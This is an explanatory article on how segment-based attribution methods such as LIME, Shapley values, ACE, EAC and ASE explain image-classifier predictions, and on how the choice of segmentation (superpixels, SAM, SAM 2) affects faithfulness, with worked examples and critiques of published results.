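# Explaining image models with borrowed segments, and the problem of abstract concepts

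## How a prediction is attributed to parts of an image

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. For an image model, these methods divide the picture into parts and score each part's contribution to the output. The outlines of the parts usually come from a separate procedure, increasingly a segmentation model, which is trained to divide images into regions. The resulting explanation can refer only to things that have an outline. This works well for objects such as dogs and wheels, but much less well for danger, the number of people in a scene, or the absence of something. Researchers have tried both to improve the outlines and to do without them.

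The model being explained is usually an image classifier. It takes a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and returns a score, normally a probability, for every class in a fixed list. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave a photograph to Google's Inception network, and the three highest scores were 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". A neural network computes these scores from the pixels in stages. Each intermediate stage is a hidden layer, and the numbers it produces for a given picture are its activations. Activations aren't labelled with concepts such as "wheel" or "fur". The methods described below use only the input pictures and output scores, not the hidden layers.

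An attribution is a score for one part of the input with respect to one class. It means, roughly, that the class score would have been lower by this much if the part had been absent. A negative attribution means that the part counted against the class. Each class needs its own set of attributions, because the same region can raise one class's score and lower another's. In the guitar photograph, the regions that supported "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which gives some idea of why the network ranked the wrong kind of guitar first. The explained model is the model that made the prediction, as distinct from any second model that helps to produce the explanation.

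### Why the parts are segments and not pixels

Changing a single pixel hardly affects a classifier's score. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook from the University of Tübingen, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the example of a cat picture whose score drops from 96.5% to 96.4% after a slight change to one pixel. Hiding many pixels at once in random combinations would have a larger effect, but a picture of height H and width W allows 2^(H×W) combinations, far too many to sample well. Such scattered changes can also act like an adversarial attack, in which tiny alterations swing the score for no visible reason. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) raised both problems in *RISE*. Their method still outputs a value for every pixel, but it draws small, coarse random masks and enlarges them smoothly, so it always hides blobs instead of scattered pixels.

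An explanation with hundreds or thousands of contributing features is also too much for anyone to take in, as Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out, even if every weight can be inspected. Grouping pixels into segments and treating each segment as one unit deals with all these problems. A tutorial for Captum, a software library for attribution, reduces a 640 × 480 photograph of a car from 307,200 pixels to 20 grid cells or, with the segmentation model SAM 2, to 14 segments.

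The older and still common choice is the superpixel, a small patch of adjoining pixels with similar colour or brightness. LIME, the method described in the next paragraphs, forms its superpixels by default with quickshift, an algorithm that does not identify objects. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes quickshift as treating each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position, and looking for places where the points are dense.

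### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For inputs similar to a given picture, LIME replaces the model being explained with one simple enough to understand.

1. Divide the image into *d* segments. Any altered copy of the image is then a string of *d* ones and zeros, with 1 for a visible segment and 0 for a hidden one. The original is all ones.
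2. Draw many random strings, and for each one paint the segments marked 0 a flat grey.
3. Run the explained model on every altered copy and record its score for the class in question.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that lightly altered copies count for more.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded scores: a constant, plus one coefficient for each visible segment.
6. Read off the coefficients. They are the attributions.

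Steps 4 and 5 amount to choosing the linear model *g* that makes this sum as small as possible, where *f* is the explained model's score, *z* an altered copy, *D* its distance from the original and σ a setting for how fast the weights fall off:

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

LIME also limits how many segments can have a nonzero coefficient; the limit was ten for the guitar photograph. The experiments in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies per picture.

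A coefficient of 0.3 means that, in the fitted model, showing the segment adds 0.3 to the score whatever else is visible. If a wheel raises the score for "car" only when the body of the car is also visible, no single coefficient can express this, and the fitted value will fall somewhere between the two effects. R² measures how closely the linear model's predictions match the recorded scores. A value near 1 indicates a close match, while a value near 0 means the linear model has missed the explained model's behaviour. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports an average R² of only 0.39 for LIME with quickshift superpixels on scanned documents. Other ways of dividing the page gave higher or lower values.

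### The Shapley value

LIME's weights and settings are matters of judgement, and different choices give different coefficients. The Shapley value instead follows a fixed rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are segments, and *v*(S) is the explained model's class score when only the segments in the set S are visible. All segments start hidden and are revealed one at a time in some order. A segment's marginal contribution is the change in the score when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all possible orders.

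An image with two segments, A and B, might have *v*(none) = 0, *v*(A) = 0.6, *v*(B) = 0.2 and *v*(both) = 0.8. The segments can be added in two orders.

| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| Average: the Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The order makes no difference here because the two segments' contributions add up, but it matters when their evidence overlaps. Suppose that *v*(both) is 0.6 instead, so that B adds nothing once A is visible. A then contributes 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 0.5. B contributes 0.2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 0.1. The simplest attribution method, which hides one segment of the complete picture at a time, would give A 0.4 and B nothing, leaving a third of the score unattributed.

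Shapley values always sum to *v*(all) − *v*(none), which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The reason is short. Along any one order the contributions are the successive steps from the score of the fully hidden image to the score of the complete one, so they add up to the distance between the two; and an average of orders that all have the same total has that total as well. For *n* segments, with N the set of all of them, the definition becomes

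$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in S come before segment *i*.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) combined this approach with LIME under the name SHAP and showed that LIME's usual weights do not recover the Shapley values. In the overlapping example, if the complete image has a weight of 1, each image with one hidden segment a weight of ½ and the fully hidden image a weight of ¼, the weighted linear fit gives about 0.47 for A and 0.07 for B, which sum to 0.53 instead of 0.6. Lundberg and Lee derived weights that do recover the Shapley values from the same kind of regression. These weights give the most influence to copies with almost everything or almost nothing visible, and force the linear model to match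 the complete and the fully hidden image exactly. An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of segments, which means 16,384 subsets for 14 segments and more than 10¹⁵ for 50. In practice the software scores only a sample of the subsets, so the published values carry sampling error.

They also proved that Shapley values are the only linear attributions with three properties: they add up to the score, a feature that is already missing gets zero, and a segment's value never falls when a change to the model makes that segment contribute at least as much in every combination. Mucsányi and colleagues find this kind of argument unconvincing, because other sets of reasonable-looking axioms single out other methods and they consider none of the axioms absolutely necessary. The objection seems right for images, since the attributions add up to the score for any *v*, including one that gives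 peculiar values for half-hidden pictures.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks sensible to a person. Ribeiro and colleagues showed how these can differ by deliberately training a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" from snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. When it labels a husky in the snow a wolf, a faithful explanation highlights the snow, even though highlighting the muzzle would look more sensible. After people saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of 27 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

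So nobody can check faithfulness by looking at the heat map or comparing it with a person's outline of the object. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful explanation includes the road and therefore matches the outline less well. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that query the explained model itself. The deletion test starts with the complete picture, hides its parts from highest to lowest attributed importance, and records the class score after each step. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred picture and reveals the parts in the same order. Each test plots the score against the fraction of the picture hidden or revealed. A good explanation makes the deletion curve fall early, so the area under it is small, and the insertion curve rise early, so the area under it is large.

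In the first two-segment example, if the segments are equal in size, hiding A and then B lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2 to 0, and the area under the curve is 0.30. An explanation that wrongly ranked B first would give scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and an area of 0.50. In the insertion test, the correct ranking gives an area of 0.50 and the wrong one gives 0.30. Both tests depend only on the ranking, so attributions of 0.6 and 0.2 get the same result as attributions of 0.41 and 0.39.

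Different methods can also do best on the two tests. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion because its early steps stay close to the real picture, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image far from it and gives higher scores to maps that spread importance widely. The paper also proposes an attribution method that does best on deletion, so its preference is not quite impartial, but its point about the starting image holds regardless.

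### What hiding a region does to the picture

LIME, Shapley values and both tests depend on removing part of an image, and something has to fill the space. An ordinary classifier's training data contains nothing like a photograph with a dozen grey patches, so the score may change partly because of the patches themselves, not just because of the missing content.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) named the effect and gave an example that Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, misclassified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling when the experimenters removed parts of it, whether they removed the most important regions, the least important or a random selection. With squares missing at random, the picture looks somewhat like a crossword. A method that used the drop in the flatworm score to measure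 the importance of the missing squares would therefore also be measuring the effect of the pattern of holes. The same paper found that this bias can make LIME's explanations inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. If hiding parts were neutral, doing so across many pictures would leave the overall mix of predicted classes unchanged, so *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses the shift in that mix as a direct measure of the bias.

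A fill colour can also hide too little. Filling a grey wall with the same grey leaves the image unchanged, so the wall gets an attribution of zero no matter how much the classifier relied on it.

Tests of faithfulness have the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that an oval region revealed on a plain canvas may score highly as a balloon, so they began the insertion test from a blurred picture. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that in one comparison of attribution methods by deletion, most methods lowered accuracy less than random erasing did once a large share of the pixels had been removed. The likelier explanation is that random holes add confusing patterns of their own, not that the methods ranked pixels worse than chance.

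One remedy is to fill the gap with what might plausibly have been there. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* does this with a generative model instead of using LIME's grey. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this the most promising way to represent a missing part, but it is slow, and the explanation now also depends on the generative model, which may well fill the gap left by a wheel with another wheel. Vision transformers allow a cleaner solution because they take an image as a list of small square patches. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that leaving the unwanted patches out of the list substantially reduces the bias. ResNet-type networks can't leave patches out, and even in a transformer a segment with a curved outline has to be rounded to whole patches.

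## How explanation methods use a separate segmentation model

LIME and Shapley values both start from an image already divided into regions, and the model being explained plays no part in dividing it. Any procedure that outlines regions will work. A trained segmentation model can outline whole objects, which is an advantage over superpixels. Researchers have also used segments for purposes other than hiding them.

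Hiding and scoring is still the most common use of segments, but a method can also collect segments from many pictures as examples of one concept, such as several dozen cut-out wheels. It then runs them through the explained model to build a concept vector, a direction in a hidden layer's activations that represents the concept. Named, outlined regions can also serve as labels for the units of a hidden layer. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022) describes Network Dissection, a method of this kind, as a check on whether single units correspond to concepts that people have marked in a special dataset.

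A segmentation error affects each kind of method differently. Suppose that one segment covers both a dog and the sofa beneath it. A method that scores segments gives the dog and the sofa a single attribution. If a method uses the segment as an example of "dog", the concept vector shifts towards sofas. If a method uses the segment to label units, it can give the name "dog" to a unit that responds to upholstery.

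### ACE and automatic concept discovery

Until 2019, researchers who wanted to know whether a classifier used a concept generally had to think of the concept themselves and collect labelled pictures of it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which uses a segmentation algorithm to propose the concepts instead. ACE explains a whole class rather than a single prediction. For the class "police van", it produces a ranked set of concepts, each a group of similar fragments from pictures of police vans.

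1. Take 50 pictures of the class and divide each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels. The algorithm is SLIC, which clusters pixels by colour and position. The coarse division can catch whole objects, the middle one parts of objects, and the fine one colours and textures.
2. Cut out every segment and resize it to the classifier's input size, with grey in any space around it.
3. Run each cut-out through the classifier and record its activations in a late hidden layer.
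4. Sort the cut-outs into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations. Keep the 40 nearest to the centre of each cluster, and drop clusters that come from only a few pictures or have very few members.
5. Score each remaining cluster with TCAV, a measure of importance. It gives the share of the class's pictures whose class score would rise if their activations moved in the cluster's direction.

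The rule against clusters from few pictures removes segments that appear by chance. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so its segments form a large cluster, while grass from a single picture is uninformative about the class. The three divisions give about 145 segments per picture, or 7,250 per class, but 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000, so most segments are discarded. Many of these are probably scraps, but ACE doesn't measure how much of the classifier's evidence is lost with them. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) question its faithfulness for this reason in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*.

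Ghorbani and colleagues decided against using trained segmentation networks for the first step because the networks needed more computation and most could not divide a picture at several levels of detail. They used superpixels instead, and accepted that some would be meaningless or would mix several things together.

The researchers applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. For police vans, the tyres and the "Police" lettering ranked high and the asphalt did not. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected. Someone choosing concepts to test in advance might well not have thought of jerseys, which is the best argument for discovering concepts automatically.

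To test whether the concepts mattered to the classifier, the researchers pasted examples of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank picture. The classifier labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. This is good evidence because it reflects the classifier's behaviour rather than anyone's opinion of the fragments. In the remaining classes, the classifier mislabelled most collages, presumably because it needed something that loose fragments lack, such as their original arrangement.

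People also found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images in 99% of the questions about ACE's concepts and in 97% of those about concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less when asked to describe a concept in one word. On average, 56% gave the most frequent word or a synonym of it. ACE does not name its concepts, so the reader has to decide whether a cluster means "wheel", "tyre" or "motorbike".

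Ghorbani and colleagues limit their claims to concepts "present in the form of groups of pixels" and add that more complex and abstract ones may be difficult to extract automatically. This limit follows from the procedure, because every step after segmentation only sorts, discards or scores the segments, and a concept that no segment contains cannot form a cluster. ACE also returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts of similar importance, and the researchers could not tell whether the network represents them differently or the clustering had split one concept into three.

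Vielhaben and colleagues object to the segments themselves. Superpixels do not depend on the model being explained, so a segment may not match anything the model treats as a unit. Resizing the segments makes this worse because it discards their original scale and can distort their proportions. Ghorbani and colleagues present the loss of scale as a benefit, noting that ACE grouped two car windows into one concept although one was twice as large as the other. But the loss is a drawback if a classifier separates toy cars from real ones partly by their size in the picture, because ACE discards that evidence.

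Grobrügge and colleagues rebuilt the procedure around SAM, the Segment Anything Model, which Meta released in 2023. SAM outlines objects and their parts in a wide range of photographs but doesn't name them. Their method, HU-MCD, takes 400 pictures per class, keeps SAM's finest division of each and ignores masks that cover less than 1% of the picture. To avoid the grey padding and the resizing, it passes the mask through the network alongside the picture, and the layers discard values that depend only on hidden pixels. The first layer still receives the whole picture, so a narrow band of surroundings leaks in around each segment. They accept this leak because the usual treatment of the edges could erase the shape of a tightly outlined object such as a tyre.

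In a study by Grobrügge and colleagues, 41 people saw a picture with one region highlighted and had to match it to one of five concepts from the same class. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD's concepts, 43% with ACE's, and 31% with those of MCD, the method that HU-MCD extends and which uses no segments. The researchers credit SAM with making the concepts easier to tell apart, since its training used outlines annotated by people. That seems likely, but HU-MCD also differs from ACE in its masking, clustering and importance scores, and the study does not separate their effects. Their explanation also gives a reason for caution, because segments that resemble the outlines people draw will be easier for people to recognise, whatever the classifier does with them.

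### Explain Any Concept

ACE and HU-MCD use segments to find concepts that recur across a class. In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) instead introduced EAC, a method that hides and scores SAM's segments in a single picture. They call each segment a concept, although the word here means only a region of that picture.

SAM first divides the picture into *n* segments. As in LIME, a string *b* of *n* ones and zeros then describes each altered copy. EAC aims at the Shapley value of each segment, which requires class scores for a great many of these copies. With the paper's settings, running the explained model on all of them took more than 24 hours for one picture. Sun and colleagues therefore run it on a smaller sample of copies and train a surrogate, a cheap substitute that has to imitate the explained model only for this picture:

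$$f'(b)=f_{\text{fc}}\bigl(h(b)\bigr)$$

The function *f*<sub>fc</sub> is the explained model's own last layer, which turns a list of features into class scores. EAC reuses it unchanged. The new part, *h*, replaces all the earlier layers. It turns the string of ones and zeros into features in the form the last layer uses. Training adjusts *h* until the surrogate's class probabilities are close to the explained model's on the sampled copies. Each picture has different segments, so each needs a new surrogate.

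EAC then estimates the Shapley values by running the surrogate on 50,000 sampled combinations of segments. Sampling is unnecessary for a picture with 15 or fewer segments, because the surrogate could run on all of the combinations, of which there are at most 32,768. EAC then selects the set of segments with the largest total Shapley value, in practice those with positive values, and displays the picture with the other segments hidden. The process took about four minutes per picture in one of the paper's ImageNet tests.

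The resulting attributions describe the surrogate, so they apply to the explained model only as far as the two models agree. Sun and colleagues criticise LIME's linear model as too simple to imitate a neural network, but they also describe the part that EAC fits as a simple linear network. If *h* is linear, each segment adds a fixed amount to each raw class score, regardless of which other segments are visible. One segment's effect can then depend on another's only through the final conversion of raw scores to probabilities. EAC would therefore still have most of LIME's difficulty with parts that matter only in combination.

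When both used SAM's segments, the surrogate had a higher insertion score than an ordinary linear one, at 81.8 versus 78.1 on ImageNet and 87.1 versus 74.9 on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Sun and colleagues did not report a score for Shapley values computed from the explained model itself, because of the running time, so the experiment does not show how much using the surrogate reduces accuracy.

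### Pixels outside every mask

SAM's masks do not always cover the whole picture. In automatic mode, SAM proposes masks at each point in a grid and discards those that have low estimated quality or duplicate another mask. If all of a region's candidate masks are discarded, the region ends up in no segment. This is likely to happen with plain backgrounds and surfaces without clear edges.

EAC defines the value of a set of segments S as

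$$v(S)=f\bigl(\text{mask}(x,\;C\setminus S)\bigr)$$

where *x* is the picture and *C* is the set of all its segments. Taken literally, the formula hides the segments that are not in S and nothing else. Pixels outside every mask then stay visible in every altered copy, including the one that should be fully hidden.

Suppose that, in the picture of the husky in the snow, SAM outlines the husky and a tree but not the snow, and that the classifier gives "wolf" a score of 0.7 for the complete picture and 0.5 when only the snow is left. Shapley values add up to *v*(all) − *v*(none), so the husky and the tree share 0.2 between them. The explanation omits the other 0.5, which is the snow's contribution.

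Sun and colleagues also describe the altered copy as an image "with only concepts in S", which could mean that the leftover pixels are always hidden. In that case, the attributions explain the score of a picture without any snow, which may be far from the 0.7 that needed explaining. On either reading, the snow cannot receive an attribution. Later methods built on SAM fix this by collecting the leftover pixels into an extra segment. This is easy to do, but it gives everything SAM missed a single score, so sky, snow and shadow may become indistinguishable.

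### What EAC's tests showed

Sun and colleagues compared EAC with LIME and other attribution methods on a ResNet-50 classifier, using the insertion and deletion metrics. Of the other methods, the best were LIME and DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction backwards through the network's layers. The scores are areas under the curve, multiplied by 100.

| Test | EAC | LIME | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
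| ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | 83.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| COCO, insertion (higher is better) | 83.4 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | 23.8 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| COCO, deletion (lower is better) | 16.6 | 17.3 | 17.0 |

According to the paper's text, DeepLIFT is second best on insertion, but in its reported figures LIME is second. EAC's insertion lead on ImageNet is therefore 6.8 points, not the stated 8.2. On deletion, EAC leads by only 1.5 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on COCO. In a separate experiment in the same paper, EAC's deletion score on ImageNet is 12.5 instead of 23.8. Since the score can differ by 11 points between experiments, the 1.5-point lead is weak evidence that EAC is better.

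The insertion result is clearer, but its cause is uncertain. The rival methods used superpixels while EAC used SAM's segments, so the comparison changed both the outlines and the scoring. Sun and colleagues tried several superpixel sizes to find a good one, but they did not run LIME on SAM's segments or EAC on superpixels. Either run would have shown how much of the lead came from the outlines. A complete dog on a blank background also looks more like an ordinary photograph than a scatter of superpixels does, which could raise EAC's insertion score even if the two methods ranked the evidence equally well.

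The human study has a different limitation, which is that its participants had no way of knowing what the classifier had relied on. Six graduate students in relevant fields compared eight explanations for each of 200 pictures, with three students choosing the most understandable explanation for each picture. At least two of the three agreed on 184 pictures, and on 137 of these they preferred EAC. DeepLIFT came next with 13. The students strongly preferred EAC, but they could judge only how plausible its explanations were. In one example, EAC highlights a whole train where the other methods highlight fragments or scattered pixels, and Sun and colleagues count this in favour of its faithfulness as well as its understandability. If the classifier had recognised the train by the tracks, the students would probably still have preferred the explanation that highlighted the train. The study by Ribeiro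 and colleagues was more informative on this point, since it tested whether explanations helped people notice that a classifier was bad.

EAC's best evidence of faithfulness is a test on classifiers with backdoors, reported in the paper's supplement. A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants during training, so that a small pattern in the picture makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer. The experimenter therefore knows the cause of the prediction in advance. Sun and colleagues took 250 pictures with such a pattern and removed the three patches that each method ranked as most important. With the BadNet attack, removing EAC's patches cut the attacker's success rate from 99% to 4%, while the best of the other methods cut it only to 47%. So EAC did find the pattern that drove the prediction. But a backdoor pattern is a compact, visible patch, the sort of thing that SAM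 outlines well, and three SAM segments may also take away more of the picture than three superpixels.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that EAC depends on SAM. Their preliminary tests suggested that SAM performed less well on some other kinds of image, and they warn that badly identified segments can harm EAC's results. A user may not notice, because EAC assigns attributions to wrong segments in the same way as to right ones.

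### Separating the outlines from the scoring

A study of video classifiers comes closer to a controlled comparison. In *Here comes the SAM*, Paiva, Teixeira and Teichrieb kept LIME's scoring and changed only the segments, using SLIC in one version and SAM 2 in the other. SAM 2, SAM's successor, can follow an object from frame to frame. Its segments therefore cover an object through the whole clip, so hiding a dancer means blacking her out in every frame. Paiva and colleagues put all the pixels that SAM 2 left unassigned into one extra segment. They tested 30 clips that three action-recognition models, TimeSformer, TPN and TANet, had all classified correctly.

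| Test | Segments | TimeSformer | TPN | TANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | SAM 2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | SLIC | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | SAM 2 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | SLIC | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

SAM 2 did no better than superpixels on insertion and worse on deletion for all three models. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that better segmentation led to more faithful explanations. It does not prove that object outlines are harmful, because thirty clips is a small sample and the two divisions also differ in granularity.

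Paiva and colleagues reply that the two tests reward fine divisions and undervalue whole objects. In a clip of tap dancing, SLIC's explanation highlights the dancer's shoes, while SAM 2's highlights the entire dancer. They consider the second more faithful because tap dancing involves the whole body. That explains why a person would mention the whole dancer, but it isn't evidence about the model, which may well recognise tap dancing by the shoes. If it does, the explanation with SAM 2 would not show this, because the shoes are in the same segment as the rest of the dancer.

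In *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, a summary of doctoral research, Hasić (2025) computed sampled Shapley values for ordinary quickshift superpixels, without SAM. On ResNet-50 the insertion score was 82.3, close to the 83.4 that Sun and colleagues reported for EAC. On MobileNet-v2, a smaller classifier, the superpixels scored 80.9 and EAC 74.7. On two other classifiers EAC was ahead by 8 and 12 points. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the scores come from separate experiments that may have used different pictures. Together with the video study, though, they make it doubtful that SAM's outlines generally improve faithfulness.

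*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) reports a more favourable result for object-like segments, but its test is weaker. It compares heat maps for six pictures across four versions of SHAP-type scoring: no segmentation, rectangular blocks, SLIC and the paper's own segmentation by meaning. The paper's own version is rated best because its highlights fall on meaningful regions and leave out the background. These criteria test the plausibility of the explanations rather than their faithfulness to the model.

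### Newer tools for pictures, video and language

Hasić's own successor to EAC, called ASE (Any Segment Explanation), combines segments from SAM and SAM 2 with a residual segment for the areas that neither covers. It also drops the surrogate and runs the explained model directly. For each segment *i* it computes two differences and adds them:

$$\bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\text{none})\bigr]+\bigl[v(\text{all})-v(\text{all without }i)\bigr]$$

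The sum adds the gain from showing the segment alone to the loss from hiding it in the complete picture. Half of this sum is exactly the Shapley value when there are only two segments, but with more segments the calculation skips every combination between the segment alone and the complete picture.

This can leave out real evidence. For example, a picture of a car might have three segments, the body and two wheels, and a classifier might give "car" a score of 1 if the body and at least one wheel are visible and 0 otherwise. Showing only one wheel leaves the score at 0, and hiding one wheel in the complete picture leaves it at 1 because the other wheel is still visible. ASE therefore gives both wheels zero, although the classifier needs at least one of them to recognise the car. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the body and 1/6 for each wheel.

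ASE needs about two runs of the explained model per segment and takes 1.6 seconds per picture, compared with 60 seconds for EAC. Hasić also reports better insertion scores than EAC's on all four classifiers and better deletion scores on three of them. On ResNet-50, insertion rises from 83.4 to 91.1 and deletion falls from 23.8 to 9.0. But ASE again changes both the segments and the scoring, and it ranks segments by showing and hiding them, the same two operations the tests use to judge it.

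Computing time is a bigger obstacle for video. Paiva and colleagues often needed several hours to segment one clip of 300 frames on a powerful consumer graphics card, and they skipped every other frame to save time. Rapid camera movement or an abrupt change of scene could also make SAM 2 lose track of its objects. The segments then broke up or stopped following anything recognisable, which made the explanation hard to interpret.

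Captum now applies the method to vision-language models, which produce text from a picture and a written instruction. In Captum's tutorial, Google's Gemma 4 describes the photograph as showing a light teal vintage Volkswagen Beetle parked in profile against a yellow wall with two brown wooden doors. Captum hides SAM 2's segments one at a time and measures the effect on each word of this description. The user can then display separate heat maps for "Volkswagen Beetle" and the phrase about the doors.

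Here too, hiding one segment at a time undervalues overlapping evidence, such as two doors that would each be enough to support the word "wooden". Captum can also produce a map for "vintage" or "parked" even if no region of the picture corresponds to the word, because the calculation needs only a word and a set of segments.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) computes Shapley values without a trained segmentation model. It uses the Tree of Shapes, a nested set of regions bounded by contours of equal brightness, and describes each region by its size and geometry as well as its contribution. An explanation can therefore show what kind of structure provided the evidence and where it was. The paper reports strong insertion and deletion results on five datasets, and participants in its user study preferred the explanations to those of standard methods.

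Meta's newest segmentation model, *SAM 3* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025), accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask for every matching object in the picture. An explanation tool could use it to find the doors in Captum's photograph by name and score them as doors. EAC, ASE and Captum's tutorial use SAM or SAM 2, so the person looking at the heat map still has to decide what each segment is.

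## How the division into segments changes the explanation

Two people can explain the same prediction with the same scoring method and get different attributions, without either making a mistake, because they split the image into different segments. LIME and the Shapley value both divide a score among the segments they are given, so using different segments changes what they score.

### Merging and splitting

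Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, with a photographer's watermark over the grass in one corner. The classifier was trained on many pictures of dogs with watermarks, so it adds 0.7 to the "dog" score when the watermark is visible and 0.2 when the dog is visible, which gives the complete picture a score of 0.9. The grass makes no difference. The table gives the Shapley values for four ways of dividing the picture. In the last two, any one piece of the watermark is enough to add the full 0.7.

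| Division | Watermark | Grass | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate segments | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Watermark merged into the grass | no segment of its own | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Watermark split into halves | 0.35 each | 0 | 0.2 |
| Watermark split into quarters | 0.175 each | 0 | 0.2 |

All four sets of values are correct, and each adds up to 0.9. After the merger, however, the heat map highlights the lawn, and a viewer will probably conclude that the classifier recognises dogs by the grass. If the viewer then retrained it on watermarked pictures of dogs indoors, that would not fix anything.

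When the watermark is split into halves, whichever half is added first raises the classifier's output by 0.7 and the other adds nothing, so each half has an average contribution, or Shapley value, of 0.35. But hiding only one half changes nothing, because the other is enough. If the classifier needed both halves, each would also have a Shapley value of 0.35, but hiding either one would lower the output by 0.7. A segment's Shapley value alone is therefore not enough to predict the effect of removing it.

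When the watermark is split into quarters, the dog ranks first, at 0.2 against 0.175 for each quarter, although the classifier has not changed. LIME does worse. If its linear model is fitted to every combination of segments without distance weights, each quarter gets only 0.0875, because a quarter affects the score only when the other three are hidden, which happens in one combination out of eight. The four coefficients sum to 0.35, half of what the watermark contributes.

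Adding up the scores of segments that belong together does not, in general, give the score they would receive as a single segment, although it does for the Shapley values of the watermark's pieces. In the earlier example of a classifier that needs a car's body and at least one wheel, the body's Shapley value is 2/3 and each wheel's is 1/6. If a single segment covers both wheels, the classifier needs both that segment and the body, so each gets 1/2. The wheels' total has risen from 1/3, and the body's value has fallen even though its outline hasn't changed.

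### The same classifier with different segments

Telnoff and colleagues, who reported the low R² for quickshift mentioned earlier, measured such effects on scanned documents. They trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 pages from RVL-CDIP, a collection of documents in 16 categories, and applied LIME to its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the classifier often confuses. They kept the classifier and LIME's scoring rule the same and varied the segments. These were superpixels from quickshift or SLIC, boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the printed text, the cells of a 4 × 4 grid, or combinations of boxes and grid cells.

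The researchers ran LIME repeatedly on each page with fresh random copies and compared the rankings of the segments. They measured consistency with a rank correlation, which is 1 when every run gives the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They also calculated R² and ran the insertion and deletion tests.

| Segments | Consistency | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
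|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's discussion swaps the deletion scores of quickshift and SLIC, and gives 0.389 for the plain grid instead of 0.126.

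Quickshift's ranking of segments is hardly better than chance, despite its good deletion score. A random ranking would be expected to score the same on the deletion and insertion tests, since both would show the classifier random selections of segments. Quickshift's two scores differ by only 0.007, compared with 0.285 for SLIC and 0.733 for text boxes. Its deletion score is good because the classifier's score seems to collapse as soon as a few fragments of the page turn black, whichever fragments they are.

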